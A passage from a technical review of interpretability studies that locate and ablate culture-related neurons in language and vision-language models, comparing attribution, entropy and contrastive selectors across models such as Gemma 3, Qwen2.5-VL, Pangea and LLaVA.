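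A neuron stays in a country's set only if its z is at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because a neuron whose scores followed a bell curve would pass it for about five of the 16 countries. "Culture-specific" here therefore means that a neuron contributes more than usual to at least one culture, and possibly to several.

### What ablation does to the answers

The table gives accuracy in percent for the intact model, after zeroing the culture-general neurons, and after zeroing the same number of random neurons, averaged over ten draws. Guessing would score 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA.

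| Model | Neurons zeroed | BLEnD, intact | BLEnD, culture | BLEnD, random | CommonsenseQA, intact | CommonsenseQA, culture | CommonsenseQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,087 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,273 | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,268 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
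| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 9,282 | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

Zeroing the selected units, less than 1% of the total, lowers every model's BLEnD score by 21 to 30 points on topics not used to select them. It also lowers scores on other tests. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 62.0% on CulturalBench, a separate set of questions about 45 countries. On BLEnD questions that require a short answer in the local language, it fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 49.1%.

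Llama-3.1-8B is the one model in which the effect was not selective. Its CommonsenseQA score fell by 25 points, nearly as much as its BLEnD score. Its score on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, about chance. Yamamoto and colleagues note that some CommonsenseQA questions involve culture, but the other five models lost at most ten points on the same questions. The neurons selected in Llama evidently support question answering more broadly.

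Random neurons are also a fairly weak baseline, because most neurons matter little for any particular task. A stronger test would zero neurons with equally high scores for a task unrelated to culture and check whether performance on BLEnD drops less than it does when the culture neurons are zeroed.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that culture neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge, and none of those examined looks like a general switch for culture. The highest-scoring unit in Gemma 3 12B, an attention unit in layer 15, has a positive score on only 29% of the BLEnD items that the model answers confidently. These items span different countries and topics. The top neuron for Iran has a positive score on 38% of Iranian items and also scores highly on items about Azerbaijan.

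Zeroing a country's own set of neurons usually lowers accuracy most for that country. The researchers ranked 16 cultures by how much accuracy each lost, with 1 for the largest loss, and averaged the ranks over the six models. For the Mexican set, Mexico averages 1.17 and Spain is next at 3.83. The effects of zeroing other sets follow cultural ties less closely. Zeroing the South Korean set affects China, Indonesia and Spain more than it does North Korea, and in Llama, zeroing the Indonesian set lowers scores for every culture.

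### The layers that hold the selected neurons

In all six models, the culture-general neurons lie mainly in early to middle feed-forward layers. Exact counts are available for the richest layers of Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers:

| Layer | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-general neurons | 429 | 409 | 491 | 469 | 685 | 785 | 612 |

These seven layers, all in the first third of the network, contain 48% of the selected neurons. An even spread would put about 150 selected neurons in each layer. The feed-forward blocks of layers 41 and 43 contain none. The culture-specific neurons are distributed similarly across the layers.

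The layer profile is less informative about which individual neurons matter. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the selection with NormAd, a set of questions about etiquette in different countries, and found 7,989 neurons, only 1,347 of which were also in the BLEnD set. If both sets had the same layer profile, roughly 200 neurons would overlap by chance, so chance does not explain the agreement. Still, changing the questions replaced five-sixths of the selected neurons in a single model. Comparing a vision-language model with its backbone would therefore require identical questions. Otherwise, a difference between tests could be mistaken for a failure to inherit neurons.

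The researchers also tested whether training these layers on other tasks erodes cultural knowledge. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on QNLI or on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, updating only about a tenth of the parameters each time. In one version, they updated the feed-forward blocks of the seven layers in the table. In the other, they updated modules without culture-general neurons, mostly attention blocks in the second half of the network but also the feed-forward blocks of layers 41 and 43.

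Both versions improved on the task they were learning. Updating the culture-rich blocks also lowered scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench, while updating the other modules had little effect on those scores. The loss of cultural knowledge depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a third of the original rate, neither version lost much. At a higher rate both did, though the culture-rich version lost it sooner.

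The experiment shows that some parts of the model are safer to retrain than others, but it doesn't show that culture neurons are the reason, because the two versions also differ in the depth and type of the modules they update. A cleaner test would retrain the same early feed-forward blocks twice, once with the culture neurons frozen and once with an equal number of other neurons frozen. The result matters for multimodal training because developers often update the whole backbone, including these early blocks.

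### The entropy selector on the same model

To compare the selectors, Yamamoto and colleagues ran Namazifard and Galke's public code on Gemma 3 12B. The entropy method again selected neurons in different layers from those found by attribution. For China, its "pure" culture neurons, those left after removing the language neurons, are concentrated in deeper layers, while the attribution-selected neurons are mainly in early to middle layers.

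The replication matched only part of the original ablation result. Zeroing the full set of a culture's entropy-selected neurons raised perplexity most on text from that culture, as Namazifard and Galke had found. Zeroing the pure culture neurons had little effect. No ablation, including that of the language neurons, noticeably changed accuracy on BLEnD, CulturalBench or NormAd.

The pure neurons may have had so little effect because few were left for some cultures. Removing the language neurons left only 60 of 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of 477 German ones. Chinese accounted for 2,462 of the 3,731 pure neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons selected using cultural text are language neurons.

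The failure to replicate is not conclusive, because Namazifard and Galke used the pre-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, while Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Other settings, such as the length of the input texts, may also have differed. Running both versions with the same settings would show whether instruction tuning explains the different results.

Gemma 3 12B is also a vision-language model, although both teams gave it only text. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it was pre-trained on a mixture of images and text, so there is no separate text-only model to compare it with to measure what it inherited. The 4B, 12B and 27B models share an image encoder of about 400 million parameters, which stayed frozen during training. The 1B model has no image encoder.

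But image training does not explain the conflict between the selectors, because the same disagreement appears in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons only in its upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the early to middle layers of its instruction-tuned version.

### Why the selectors disagree

One possible explanation is that the neurons that fire mostly on a culture's text differ from those that contribute to answers about it. If so, most entropy-selected neurons should have low attribution scores on BLEnD, and many attribution-selected neurons should fire about equally often on text from every culture. Neither team reports testing these predictions.

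On other tasks, the choice of scoring rule can matter a great deal. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked language neurons both by gradient times activation and by activation strength, then ablated the top-ranked ones. With the gradient ranking, only Chinese had neurons whose removal reliably affected that language in particular. With the activation ranking, the asymmetry between languages flipped. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared several scoring rules for finding groups of neurons that drive particular predictions. The product of activation and gradient gave the best coverage, and rules based on activation alone did substantially worse than every rule that used gradients.

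Firing counts miss neurons with negative activations, but these neurons can still have high attribution scores, so they could also contribute. If they do, the neurons that only attribution finds should often have negative activations on the relevant tokens. However, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the most effective language neurons were those picked by both LAPE and a selector that includes negative values. The simple attribution estimate can also have the wrong sign when gate inputs are strongly negative, so ablation would have to confirm any culture neurons with negative activations.

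The tests of importance also differ. A neuron that helps the model write fluent Persian could matter for perplexity but not for choosing the right option in a BLEnD item. If this explanation is right, zeroing the attribution-selected neurons should harm BLEnD accuracy much more than perplexity on cultural text. The replication supports the explanation for the entropy-selected neurons, since the full sets affected perplexity but not accuracy. The explanation does not account for the pure culture neurons, which had little effect on either measure.

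The multiple-choice questions were also all in English, the language that zeroing entropy-selected neurons affected least in the perplexity test. If those neurons mainly support particular languages, zeroing the Chinese ones should impair answers to questions asked in Chinese. BLEnD's short-answer questions cover 13 languages, so researchers could test this with existing data.

The best-supported explanation is that culture, unlike language, is not present in every token. Almost every word of a Chinese sentence shows that it is Chinese, but a question about school snacks in the UK may contain only two or three words that depend on knowledge of British customs. A firing rate averages over all tokens, so it could miss a neuron that matters only at those words. If this explanation is right, averaging over tokens should also change the results of an attribution method.

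Yamamoto and colleagues ran this test in Gemma 3 12B. They kept the questions, controls and gradients the same, but scored each neuron by its mean over tokens instead of its maximum. The selected neurons then lay mainly in very early and very late layers. Zeroing them lowered BLEnD accuracy only from 64.2% to 59.5%, whereas zeroing the neurons selected by maximum lowered it to 37.9%. So the way a method combines scores across tokens can by itself change which layers the selected neurons lie in.

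It is puzzling that choosing neurons by their maximum token score selects neurons whose ablation does much more damage than those chosen by the mean. Ablation zeroes a neuron at every token, so the first-order estimate of its total effect is the sum of its token scores. Within a question, the sum ranks neurons in the same order as the mean, so if the estimate were accurate, the mean should select the more damaging neurons. The maximum must work for reasons that the linear estimate leaves out, perhaps because zeroing thousands of neurons together has effects that the individual scores don't capture. The measured damage is still good evidence that the early to middle neurons matter, and stronger evidence than the formula alone.

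### Language neurons in a traced circuit

Attribution does not always place neurons in early layers. Arora and colleagues used RelP to trace how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B names the opposite of a word. They gave it six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages, for 54 prompts in all. For each neuron, they measured how well its attribution score separated prompts that shared a given language, word or quality (such as temperature) from the rest.

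They found hundreds of neurons that strongly distinguish a language, spread through the whole network with a large peak in the final layers. Neurons for a particular word, such as one in layer 16 for "hot", lie in the early and middle layers, and neurons for a quality lie only in the middle layers. No single neuron controls the output language. With only six prompts per language, some neurons may have passed the test by chance, but the difference in depth between language neurons and meaning neurons fits the results for culture. Neurons for knowledge of a custom would resemble the word and quality neurons, while culture neurons selected by entropy from texts in six languages would resemble the language neurons.

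The layers that contain high-scoring neurons also depend on the token's position. In the subject-verb task, the neurons with high scores at the subject noun were mostly in the middle layers. At the last word before the verb, where the model predicts a form such as "has" or "have", many were in the final layers.

This suggests a limit on the finding that culture neurons lie in the early-to-middle layers. In BLEnD's multiple-choice format, the model answers with a letter, so its last layers never have to put cultural knowledge into words. The control set has the same options and also requires a letter, so subtracting it removes much of the contribution of neurons that produce the letter. The method is therefore unlikely to select late neurons that turn knowledge of a custom into a phrase. Yamamoto and colleagues used short-answer questions to test their neurons but not to select them. Selecting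 neurons on those answers, in English and in the local language, would show whether a second group of culture neurons appears in the late layers.

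## Culture-sensitive neurons in vision-language models

Zhao and colleagues looked for culture neurons in models that answer questions about photographs. They ran the same selectors on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, ablated the neurons each selector found, and plotted which layers those neurons were in. The two models with Qwen backbones had similar depth profiles, which the researchers attribute to the backbones being closely related. If they are right, culture neurons keep their layout when a text model is converted into a vision-language model.

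### From photographs to firing rates

The questions come from CVQA, a collection of photographs with multiple-choice questions, each tagged with a country and a language. One photograph tagged India-Marathi shows tilgul, a sweet made of sesame seeds and jaggery. Zhao and colleagues used 10,374 questions with 39 different tags. They pooled six Indian tags into one group, four Indonesian tags into another, and the tags of seven Spanish-speaking countries, including Spain and Uruguay, into a third. They kept the other 22 tags separate, which gives 25 "cultures". Ethiopia counts as two of these because it has separate tags for Amharic and Oromo.

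The models received every question and answer option in CVQA's own English translation. This removes most of the overlap between language and culture in Namazifard and Galke's design, which paired each culture with its own language. Some overlap remains because photographs can show signs in a local script and the options can include local names for dishes or places.

Zhao and colleagues used half of the questions to select neurons and the other half to test them. On the selection half, they recorded the gate activation of every feed-forward neuron in the backbone, and kept the recording only if the model answered correctly. For each neuron and each culture c, they then calculated the firing rate P(c) and a measure that also reflects strength:

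M(c) = sum of the positive activations, divided by the number of tokens

Keeping only correct answers still lets in lucky guesses. A model that knows the answer to a third of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get half right, and a third of its correct answers will be guesses. Pangea and LLaVA have median accuracies of about 50%, and Qwen2.5-VL about 60%. Pangea answered only 22 of the 101 Japanese selection questions correctly, which is below chance, so its "Japanese" neurons may reflect little more than luck. Zhao and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Pangea's odd ablation results for Japan.

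The two halves also differ in difficulty for some cultures. Pangea answered 38% of the Pakistani questions correctly in the selection half and 63% in the test half. For Sri Lanka, it answered 34% and 62% correctly. With about 110 questions per half, the scores from a random split would typically differ by around 7 points, so the split was probably not random with respect to difficulty. The firing rates for these two cultures are based on about 40 photographs each.

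The rates pool image and text tokens, excluding padding and special markers. Most of these are probably image tokens, since even a small photograph can take up 256 positions in Qwen2.5-VL, while the instructions, question and options may take up about a hundred. P(c) therefore largely measures how the backbone responds to the look of a country's photographs. A neuron that fires on snow could be mistaken for one specific to Norway, and firing only on one decisive word would barely change a neuron's average.

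### Four scores for the same recordings

The simplest selector ranks neurons by their firing rate, P(c). A second uses activation entropy, computed with the LAPE formula but over cultures instead of languages. A third, mean activation difference, is M(c) minus the average of M over the other 24 cultures, so it accounts for activation strength.

The fourth is the researchers' own proposal, Contrastive Activation Margin, or ConAct. (The first version of the paper called it Contrastive Activation Selection, or CAS.) It compares the culture in which a neuron fires most often only with the runner-up:

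score = P(top culture) − P(second culture)

The neuron counts as a candidate only for its top culture. Zhao and colleagues designed this score for neurons whose activity varies a lot across cultures, for which a large distance from the mean could simply reflect that variability.

The three invented neurons in the table show how much the scores can disagree. The examples assume four cultures and an activation of 1 whenever a neuron fires, so M equals P.

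| Firing rates | Entropy (maximum 1.39) | Lead over mean of the others | Lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.30, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. ConAct selects the neuron in the first row, which an entropy selector would reject because it fires often in every culture. Mean difference selects the second, which responds about equally to two cultures. ConAct would not select such a neuron, for example one that responds equally to China and Singapore. Entropy selects the third, although in practice an activity filter might remove it. For every selector except ConAct and the random baseline, Zhao and colleagues describe a filter that discards neurons whose firing rate is outside the top 5% of all rates.

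The 1% of neurons kept for each culture (about 5,304 in Qwen2.5-VL) is a fixed quota, so it doesn't measure how many culture neurons exist. ConAct assigns each neuron to at most one culture, so its 25 sets cannot overlap, and if they are all full, they make up a quarter of the backbone's neurons. Many of these neurons must have small margins.

The entropy selector probably could not find 5,304 neurons for each culture. It also assigns each neuron to a single culture, but it chooses only among neurons that pass the activity filter. A neuron's activity differs little between cultures (the standard deviation averages about 0.015 in Qwen2.5-VL), so the neurons that pass are likely to be mostly the same for every culture and not much more than 5% of the total. Divided among 25 cultures, they would fall far short of 5,304 each. The selector also ranks each culture's candidates by firing rate and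 uses entropy only to form the pool and break ties. Its results here therefore don't cleanly test entropy against margin.

### What the ablations changed

Zhao and colleagues set each culture's neurons to zero and reran the test questions. The self-cross gap is the change in accuracy on the neurons' own culture minus the average change on other cultures, so a more negative gap means the damage is more specific to that culture. The table gives the accuracy changes in percentage points, the gaps as published, and the share of answers that changed, whether right or wrong.

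| Model | Selector | Accuracy, own culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Self-cross gap | Answers changed, own | Answers changed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Firing rate | +0.96 | +1.07 | −0.08 | 17.05% | 17.21% |
| | Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 4.64% | 4.12% |
| | Mean difference | −4.64 | −1.31 | −3.33 | 12.03% | 5.96% |
| | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 | 12.61% | 4.25% |
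| Pangea-7B | Firing rate | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.11 | 24.10% | 23.82% |
| | Entropy | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 6.52% | 6.18% |
| | Mean difference | −4.20 | −1.34 | −2.86 | 13.55% | 8.80% |
| | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 | 12.99% | 7.34% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Firing rate | −2.50 | −2.74 | +0.24 | 17.82% | 17.74% |
| | Entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | 11.44% | 11.28% |
| | Mean difference | −1.46 | −0.53 | −0.93 | 7.74% | 6.56% |
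| | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 9.58% | 7.63% |

Zeroing the neurons with the highest firing rates for a culture changes many answers, but the effect is not specific to that culture, presumably because the busiest neurons are much the same for every culture. ConAct is far more selective. In Qwen2.5-VL, zeroing a culture's own ConAct neurons changes 12.61% of answers, compared with 4.25% for another culture's ConAct neurons and 4.66% for neurons chosen at random.

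These averages come from small test sets, with between 100 and 203 questions per culture apart from the three pooled groups. On 150 questions, a loss of 5.5 points is about eight answers. If ConAct ablation changes about 19 of the 150 answers, the standard error of the change in accuracy is at most about 3 points. The result for a single culture is therefore usually weak evidence, even when the loss is large, as with Romania in Pangea (11.3 points, or 17 of 151 questions) or Ireland (8.6 points, or 14 of 163).

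Averaging over 25 cultures reduces the standard error to roughly 0.6 points. The gaps of −4.88 in Qwen2.5-VL and −3.61 in Pangea are many times larger, so the average effect is very unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be in the test half. LLaVA's gap of −0.76 is not clearly different from zero, but its share of changed answers is 1.95 points higher for a culture's own neurons, which is firmer evidence of some specificity. Judged against the same standard error, ConAct's lead over mean difference is fairly convincing in Qwen2.5-VL (1.55 points), small in Pangea (0.75) and slightly negative in LLaVA.

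Part of ConAct's advantage comes from not letting the cultures' neuron sets overlap, so ablating one culture's set never removes a neuron from another's. Mean difference can assign a neuron to several cultures, and in Pangea it causes noticeable side effects among related African and Asian groups. The two selectors do almost the same damage to the target culture in Pangea (−4.33 and −4.20), and ConAct leads mainly because it damages other cultures less. Neurons shared between cultures may be just as much a part of how the model handles culture, but the gap penalizes a selector for finding them.

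The gap does correct for general shifts in accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on Bulgarian questions and on those from Amharic-speaking Ethiopia tends to rise whichever culture's neurons are zeroed, while accuracy on Brazilian and Chinese questions falls. These shifts cancel out in the overall average because every culture's questions are tested both with its own neurons zeroed and with other cultures' neurons zeroed.

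Depth doesn't explain the damage either. The random baseline draws neurons evenly from the whole network, but Zhao and colleagues also tried a random baseline with the same number of neurons per layer as ConAct, and the two baselines gave comparable results. So the damage depends on which neurons the selector picks within a layer.

The effect is still modest in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-VL answers about 60% of the questions correctly, against 25% for guessing, and zeroing a culture's ConAct neurons lowers its accuracy by about 5.5 points, or roughly a sixth of its margin above chance. Most of what the model needs to answer these questions must lie elsewhere or exist in more than one place. The researchers suggest that cultural information is spread more diffusely in LLaVA. It is also possible that these selectors, which count positive gate activations, miss the relevant neurons in a Mistral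 backbone. The published abstract is a little more cautious than the first version, calling the ablations "diagnostic" tests rather than "causal" ones.

### Where the selected neurons lie

The profile depends on both the model and the selector:

| Model | Firing rate and entropy | Mean difference | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Layer 0 and layers 6–8, few deeper | Similar, with few in layers 15–18 | Spread more evenly over middle and late layers |
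| Pangea-7B (28 layers) | Very similar to Qwen2.5-VL | Very similar to Qwen2.5-VL | Very similar to Qwen2.5-VL |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B (32 layers) | First and last layers, some in 1–20, few in 21–27 | Layers 15–24 | More in layers 0–6 |

Zhao and colleagues describe where culture-sensitive neurons lie in three ways. In the introduction, they report "noticeable concentrations in mid-to-late layers". In the results section, they place the neurons of Qwen2.5-VL in layer 0 and layers 6–8, with relatively few in deeper layers. In the list of findings before the conclusion, they report clusters in the "foremost and early mid" layers. The abstract of the published version says only that the neurons cluster in specific layers "in a model-dependent way", without saying how deep those layers are.

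The last description is the safest. "Mid-to-late" fits the mean difference results in LLaVA and, to some extent, the ConAct results in Qwen2.5-VL, but not the general pattern in the two Qwen-based models. Layers 6–8 are still early, so anyone who cites the paper for late culture neurons in Qwen2.5-VL is relying on its introduction, which conflicts with its results.

The paper shows the profiles only as heatmaps with a logarithmic color scale, so a more precise comparison would need counts per layer. On such a scale, the difference between a layer with 1,000 neurons and one with 100 looks smaller than it is, so "more evenly" could describe quite different distributions. For LLaVA, the researchers call ConAct's profile sparser than mean difference's, although both selectors have the same quota. They may mean that fewer layers stand out, or one selector may not have filled its quota for every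 culture.

Zhao and colleagues always zeroed a culture's neurons in all layers at once, so the ablations don't show which layers matter. Zeroing the early cluster in Qwen2.5-VL could cause most of the loss in accuracy, or almost none of it, with the rest coming from the neurons that ConAct finds deeper in the network. Zeroing the culture's neurons in layers 0–8 and layers 9–27 separately would distinguish these cases and take little compute.

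There is some reason to doubt the cluster in layer 0. Zhao and colleagues averaged all their scores over tokens, and when Yamamoto and colleagues tested averaging, it picked out less important neurons at both ends of the network. Neurons in layer 0 also receive vectors that have passed through only one round of attention, so they can respond to a recurring word or a common visual texture without any information about what the photograph shows as a whole.

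The recordings also leave out attention heads. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) proposes that attention heads help retrieve cultural knowledge, while feed-forward blocks matter more for storing it. If so, a profile of feed-forward neurons would show where the model stores the knowledge but could miss the layers where it retrieves that knowledge for an answer.

### Does the resemblance show inheritance?

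Zhao and colleagues call the similarity between Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL "largely expected", because Pangea's backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, is the direct predecessor of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They add that both have 28 layers. Two details beyond the overall appearance of the heatmaps give this explanation some support.

In both Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, the pooled Spanish-speaking group stands out from the other cultures, with its neurons concentrated in layers 0–5. Both models also have many neurons whose standard deviation across cultures exceeds their mean activation. Qwen2.5-VL has 65,101 (12.27%) and Pangea has 50,772 (9.57%), but LLaVA has only 148 (0.03%). The two models share these patterns even though Qwen2.5-VL had far more multimodal training than Pangea. LLaVA was tested on the same photographs and questions, so the test material alone can't explain why the other two resemble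 each other and not LLaVA.

Still, neither detail is specific to inheritance. The Spanish-speaking group has 1,027 selection questions from seven countries, while a typical single culture has between 100 and 200 from one. Its firing rates are therefore less noisy and closer to the average over all cultures. A margin score rewards extreme rates, so the Spanish-speaking group will seldom lead by much, and the selector has to fill the group's quota with neurons that barely favor it. These could easily lie in different layers from those of a small group with noisy rates. If this explanation is right, the pooled Indonesian group should show a similar pattern, and it does have an unusually large share of its neurons in layers 6–8 of Qwen2.5-VL. But so does Bulgaria, a single country with 185 selection questions, so pooling cannot fully explain the pattern. Repeating the selection with 150 randomly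 drawn Spanish-language questions would show how much of the pattern is due to sample size.

The shares of highly variable neurons are also hard to interpret. A neuron passes the test if its spread is large relative to its mean, so a nearly silent neuron can pass with a very small spread. The average spread is actually largest in LLaVA, at 0.020, compared with 0.017 in Pangea and 0.015 in Qwen2.5-VL. The two Qwen-based models may simply have many more neurons that are nearly silent on this material. That would be a real similarity between them, and possibly an inherited one, but it has no obvious connection with culture.

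A larger problem is that the study includes no text-only model. Without the profile of Qwen2-7B-Instruct before its multimodal training, it is unclear whether Pangea kept that profile or acquired a new one. The shared architecture and similar training text remain possible explanations, and LLaVA is a weak control because it differs in both. A 28-layer vision-language model built on another developer's backbone would be a more informative control.

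Even a perfect match between Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL would bear only on whether the profile is inherited. Measuring unit overlap directly requires models derived from the same weights.

Researchers could test the claim on models like Pangea, which are trained in two stages. After the first stage, the model can already process images but still has its original text backbone. If this intermediate model has the clusters in layer 0 and layers 6–8 when it is given the CVQA photographs, the layout must come from the text backbone. If the clusters appear only after the second stage, multimodal training created them. The intermediate model would probably answer fewer questions correctly, so the comparison should use the same photographs for both stages, whether or not the answers are right.

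### Against the text-only Qwen2.5-7B

Namazifard and Galke profiled the culture neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL, and these probably lie mostly in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues, however, found clusters in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL. This difference looks like evidence against inheritance, as if multimodal training had moved the culture neurons from the late layers to the early ones.

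That conclusion would be premature, since almost everything else differs between the two measurements:

| | Qwen2.5-7B, Namazifard and Galke | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text in six languages | Photographs with English questions |
| Cultures | 6 | 25 |
| Data per culture | 10 million tokens | About 40 to 600 correctly answered questions |
| Selection | 1,004 neurons in total | Up to about 5,304 per culture |
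| Neurons considered | 100,352 stated | 530,432 |

The language of the input is probably the most important difference. Late neurons in language models tend to be tied to the language that the model is about to write, so a test of six cultures in six languages will pick them up, while an English-only test will not. Using English questions and no images, Yamamoto and colleagues also found culture neurons in the early to middle layers of models including Qwen3-14B. Given that result, multimodal training is not needed to explain the early clusters in Qwen2.5-VL.

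The uncertain neuron count for Qwen2.5-7B adds to the difficulty. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues evidently examined every feed-forward neuron in both Qwen-based models, since their percentages of highly variable neurons match a total of 530,432 in each.

Two more runs would make the studies comparable. Qwen2.5-VL can be run on Namazifard and Galke's multilingual texts without images, and Qwen2.5-7B can be run on CVQA questions with a written description in place of each photograph. If culture neurons then appear in late layers of Qwen2.5-VL and early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, their location depends on the input, and the backbone's layout may be intact. If each model's culture neurons stay in the layers already reported for that model on both kinds of input, training has changed the layout.

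### Recognizing a culture and naming it

CVQA prompts include all four possible answers. The model has to write out the correct one, but it can copy the text from the prompt instead of producing a cultural label on its own. Late layers appear to matter more in image captioning, where the model has no answers to copy.

*When East Asia Loses Its Names* (2026) distinguishes two errors in captions for images of Chinese, Japanese and Korean artifacts. A model may name the wrong neighboring country, typically by attributing an object from a less represented country to a more dominant one. Or it may replace the national label with a broader one such as "Asian", which the paper calls cultural generalization. An analysis of token probabilities links naming the wrong country to early errors, in the image encoder or in the combined representation of image and text. It associates the loss of the national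 label more often with certain later layers of the language model, when the model is uncertain about the culture.

This evidence is correlational and concerns whole layers and token probabilities, not neurons. Still, it suggests that the "early" and "late" explanations can both be right for the same photograph. An early error passes the wrong country to the later layers, while in a late error the model may have had the information to say "Korean" but produced a vaguer word. Neurons involved in that choice of word would have little effect on a CVQA question that already lists the correct dish among its options.

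Text-only models show a similar delay between holding cultural information and using it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythological figures with activation patching, which copies the residual stream at one layer from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The paper measured how often the patched model then preferred the name from the first prompt's culture. This rate stayed at its baseline through roughly the first third of the layers, rose through the middle, and peaked in the last quarter, at a median of 0.75. The names also became readable in the residual stream at about that depth, while a trained classifier could detect the culture at a different stage.

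The late peak is partly a result of the method. Near the end of the network, the residual stream at the last token already contains the word the model is about to produce, so copying it transfers the answer regardless of the subject. The rise through the middle layers is more informative because it shows roughly when cultural information begins to affect the choice of name. In both the captioning and the mythology experiments, the late layers may therefore determine whether the model produces a cultural label or another word, after earlier layers have largely identified the culture.

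## Domain, modality and emotion neurons in multimodal models

Neurons for image domains, modalities and emotions do not all lie at the same depth as culture neurons. The emotion studies are the most useful for studying inheritance because they apply the same selectors to several models known or likely to descend from Qwen2.5-7B.

### Image domains

*MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of domain-specific neurons in vision-language models. It measured activation entropy across five kinds of images instead of across languages: everyday scenes, medical scans, documents, satellite and aerial images, and views from a car. The study used LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, each with a version of Vicuna-7B as its backbone. LLaVA-NeXT processed about 20 million tokens of images and questions per domain.

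Huo and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy separately in the image encoder, the connector and the backbone, because firing patterns differ between these modules. In the encoders, domain neurons lie mostly in early and middle layers, with document neurons closest to the input. The researchers suggest this is because documents consist largely of simple lines and shapes. LLaVA-NeXT's connector has only one layer of neurons, so there are no layers to compare. InstructBLIP's connector is a small transformer that extracts image features relevant to the question, and its neurons for the driving domain increase in number near the output.

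In both backbones, the number of domain neurons rises to a peak in the middle layers, falls sharply, and rises again near the output. In LLaVA-NeXT's backbone, satellite and aerial images have 2,120 neurons, while documents have 423. Satellite images and driving together account for 64% of the counts, so the combined curve mostly reflects these two domains.

Huo and colleagues interpret the curve as three stages. The early layers align image features with the word-vector space, which requires more and more domain neurons. The middle layers process the aligned features in a general form, with few domain neurons. The late layers produce the response, which again requires task-specific neurons.

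They checked this account with the logit lens, which converts each layer's residual stream into word probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities stayed high in the first layers, dropped steeply in the middle and rose slightly at the end. In a 13B version of LLaVA-NeXT, however, the final rise appeared only at image tokens. At text tokens, entropy fell from 8.47 at layer 11 to 2.44 at layer 28 and 2.27 at layer 40.

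The check only weakly supports the three stages. Predictions usually become more certain toward a language model's final layers, and Huo and colleagues note a similar curve in text models processing languages other than English. The late rise in neuron counts also can't come from producing answers, because the models processed only images and questions during neuron selection. At each position, the late layers were predicting the next word of the question. Neurons there may respond to the typical wording of medical or driving questions, which researchers could test by asking the same questions about every kind of image.

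InstructBLIP offers a clue about inheritance because its developers kept the language model frozen during multimodal training. Its backbone still has the weights of a text-only model, so the rise, fall and rise there cannot result from multimodal training. LLaVA-NeXT's backbone did change in training, and its profile has the same general shape. The two models are not a clean before-and-after comparison, though, because the name Vicuna-7B covers releases based on both the first LLaMA and LLaMA-2.

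Ablation gives little reason to think that the selected neurons matter much. Zeroing the satellite neurons in all of LLaVA-NeXT's modules lowered accuracy on satellite questions from 42.5% to 38.5%, but zeroing only those in the backbone lowered it to 41.0%. In InstructBLIP, zeroing each domain's backbone neurons raised accuracy in that domain, for instance from 28.1% to 32.6% on medical questions. The clearest effect was in the 13B model, where zeroing the backbone's satellite neurons lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Huo and colleagues did not report how zeroing one domain's neurons affected accuracy in the others, so even this drop may not be specific to the satellite domain.

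The driving results look unreliable. Zeroing the driving neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's connector left the model's final hidden state unchanged, yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. The paper also lists 20.6 for the intact InstructBLIP, so one of the baselines may be a copying error.

### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted neurons by the kind of token that activates them. They ran LLaVA 1.5 on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. They then rescaled each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10. They labeled an example visual if more than four image tokens scored above 2, text if more than two text tokens scored above 3, multimodal if it met both conditions, and unknown if it met neither.

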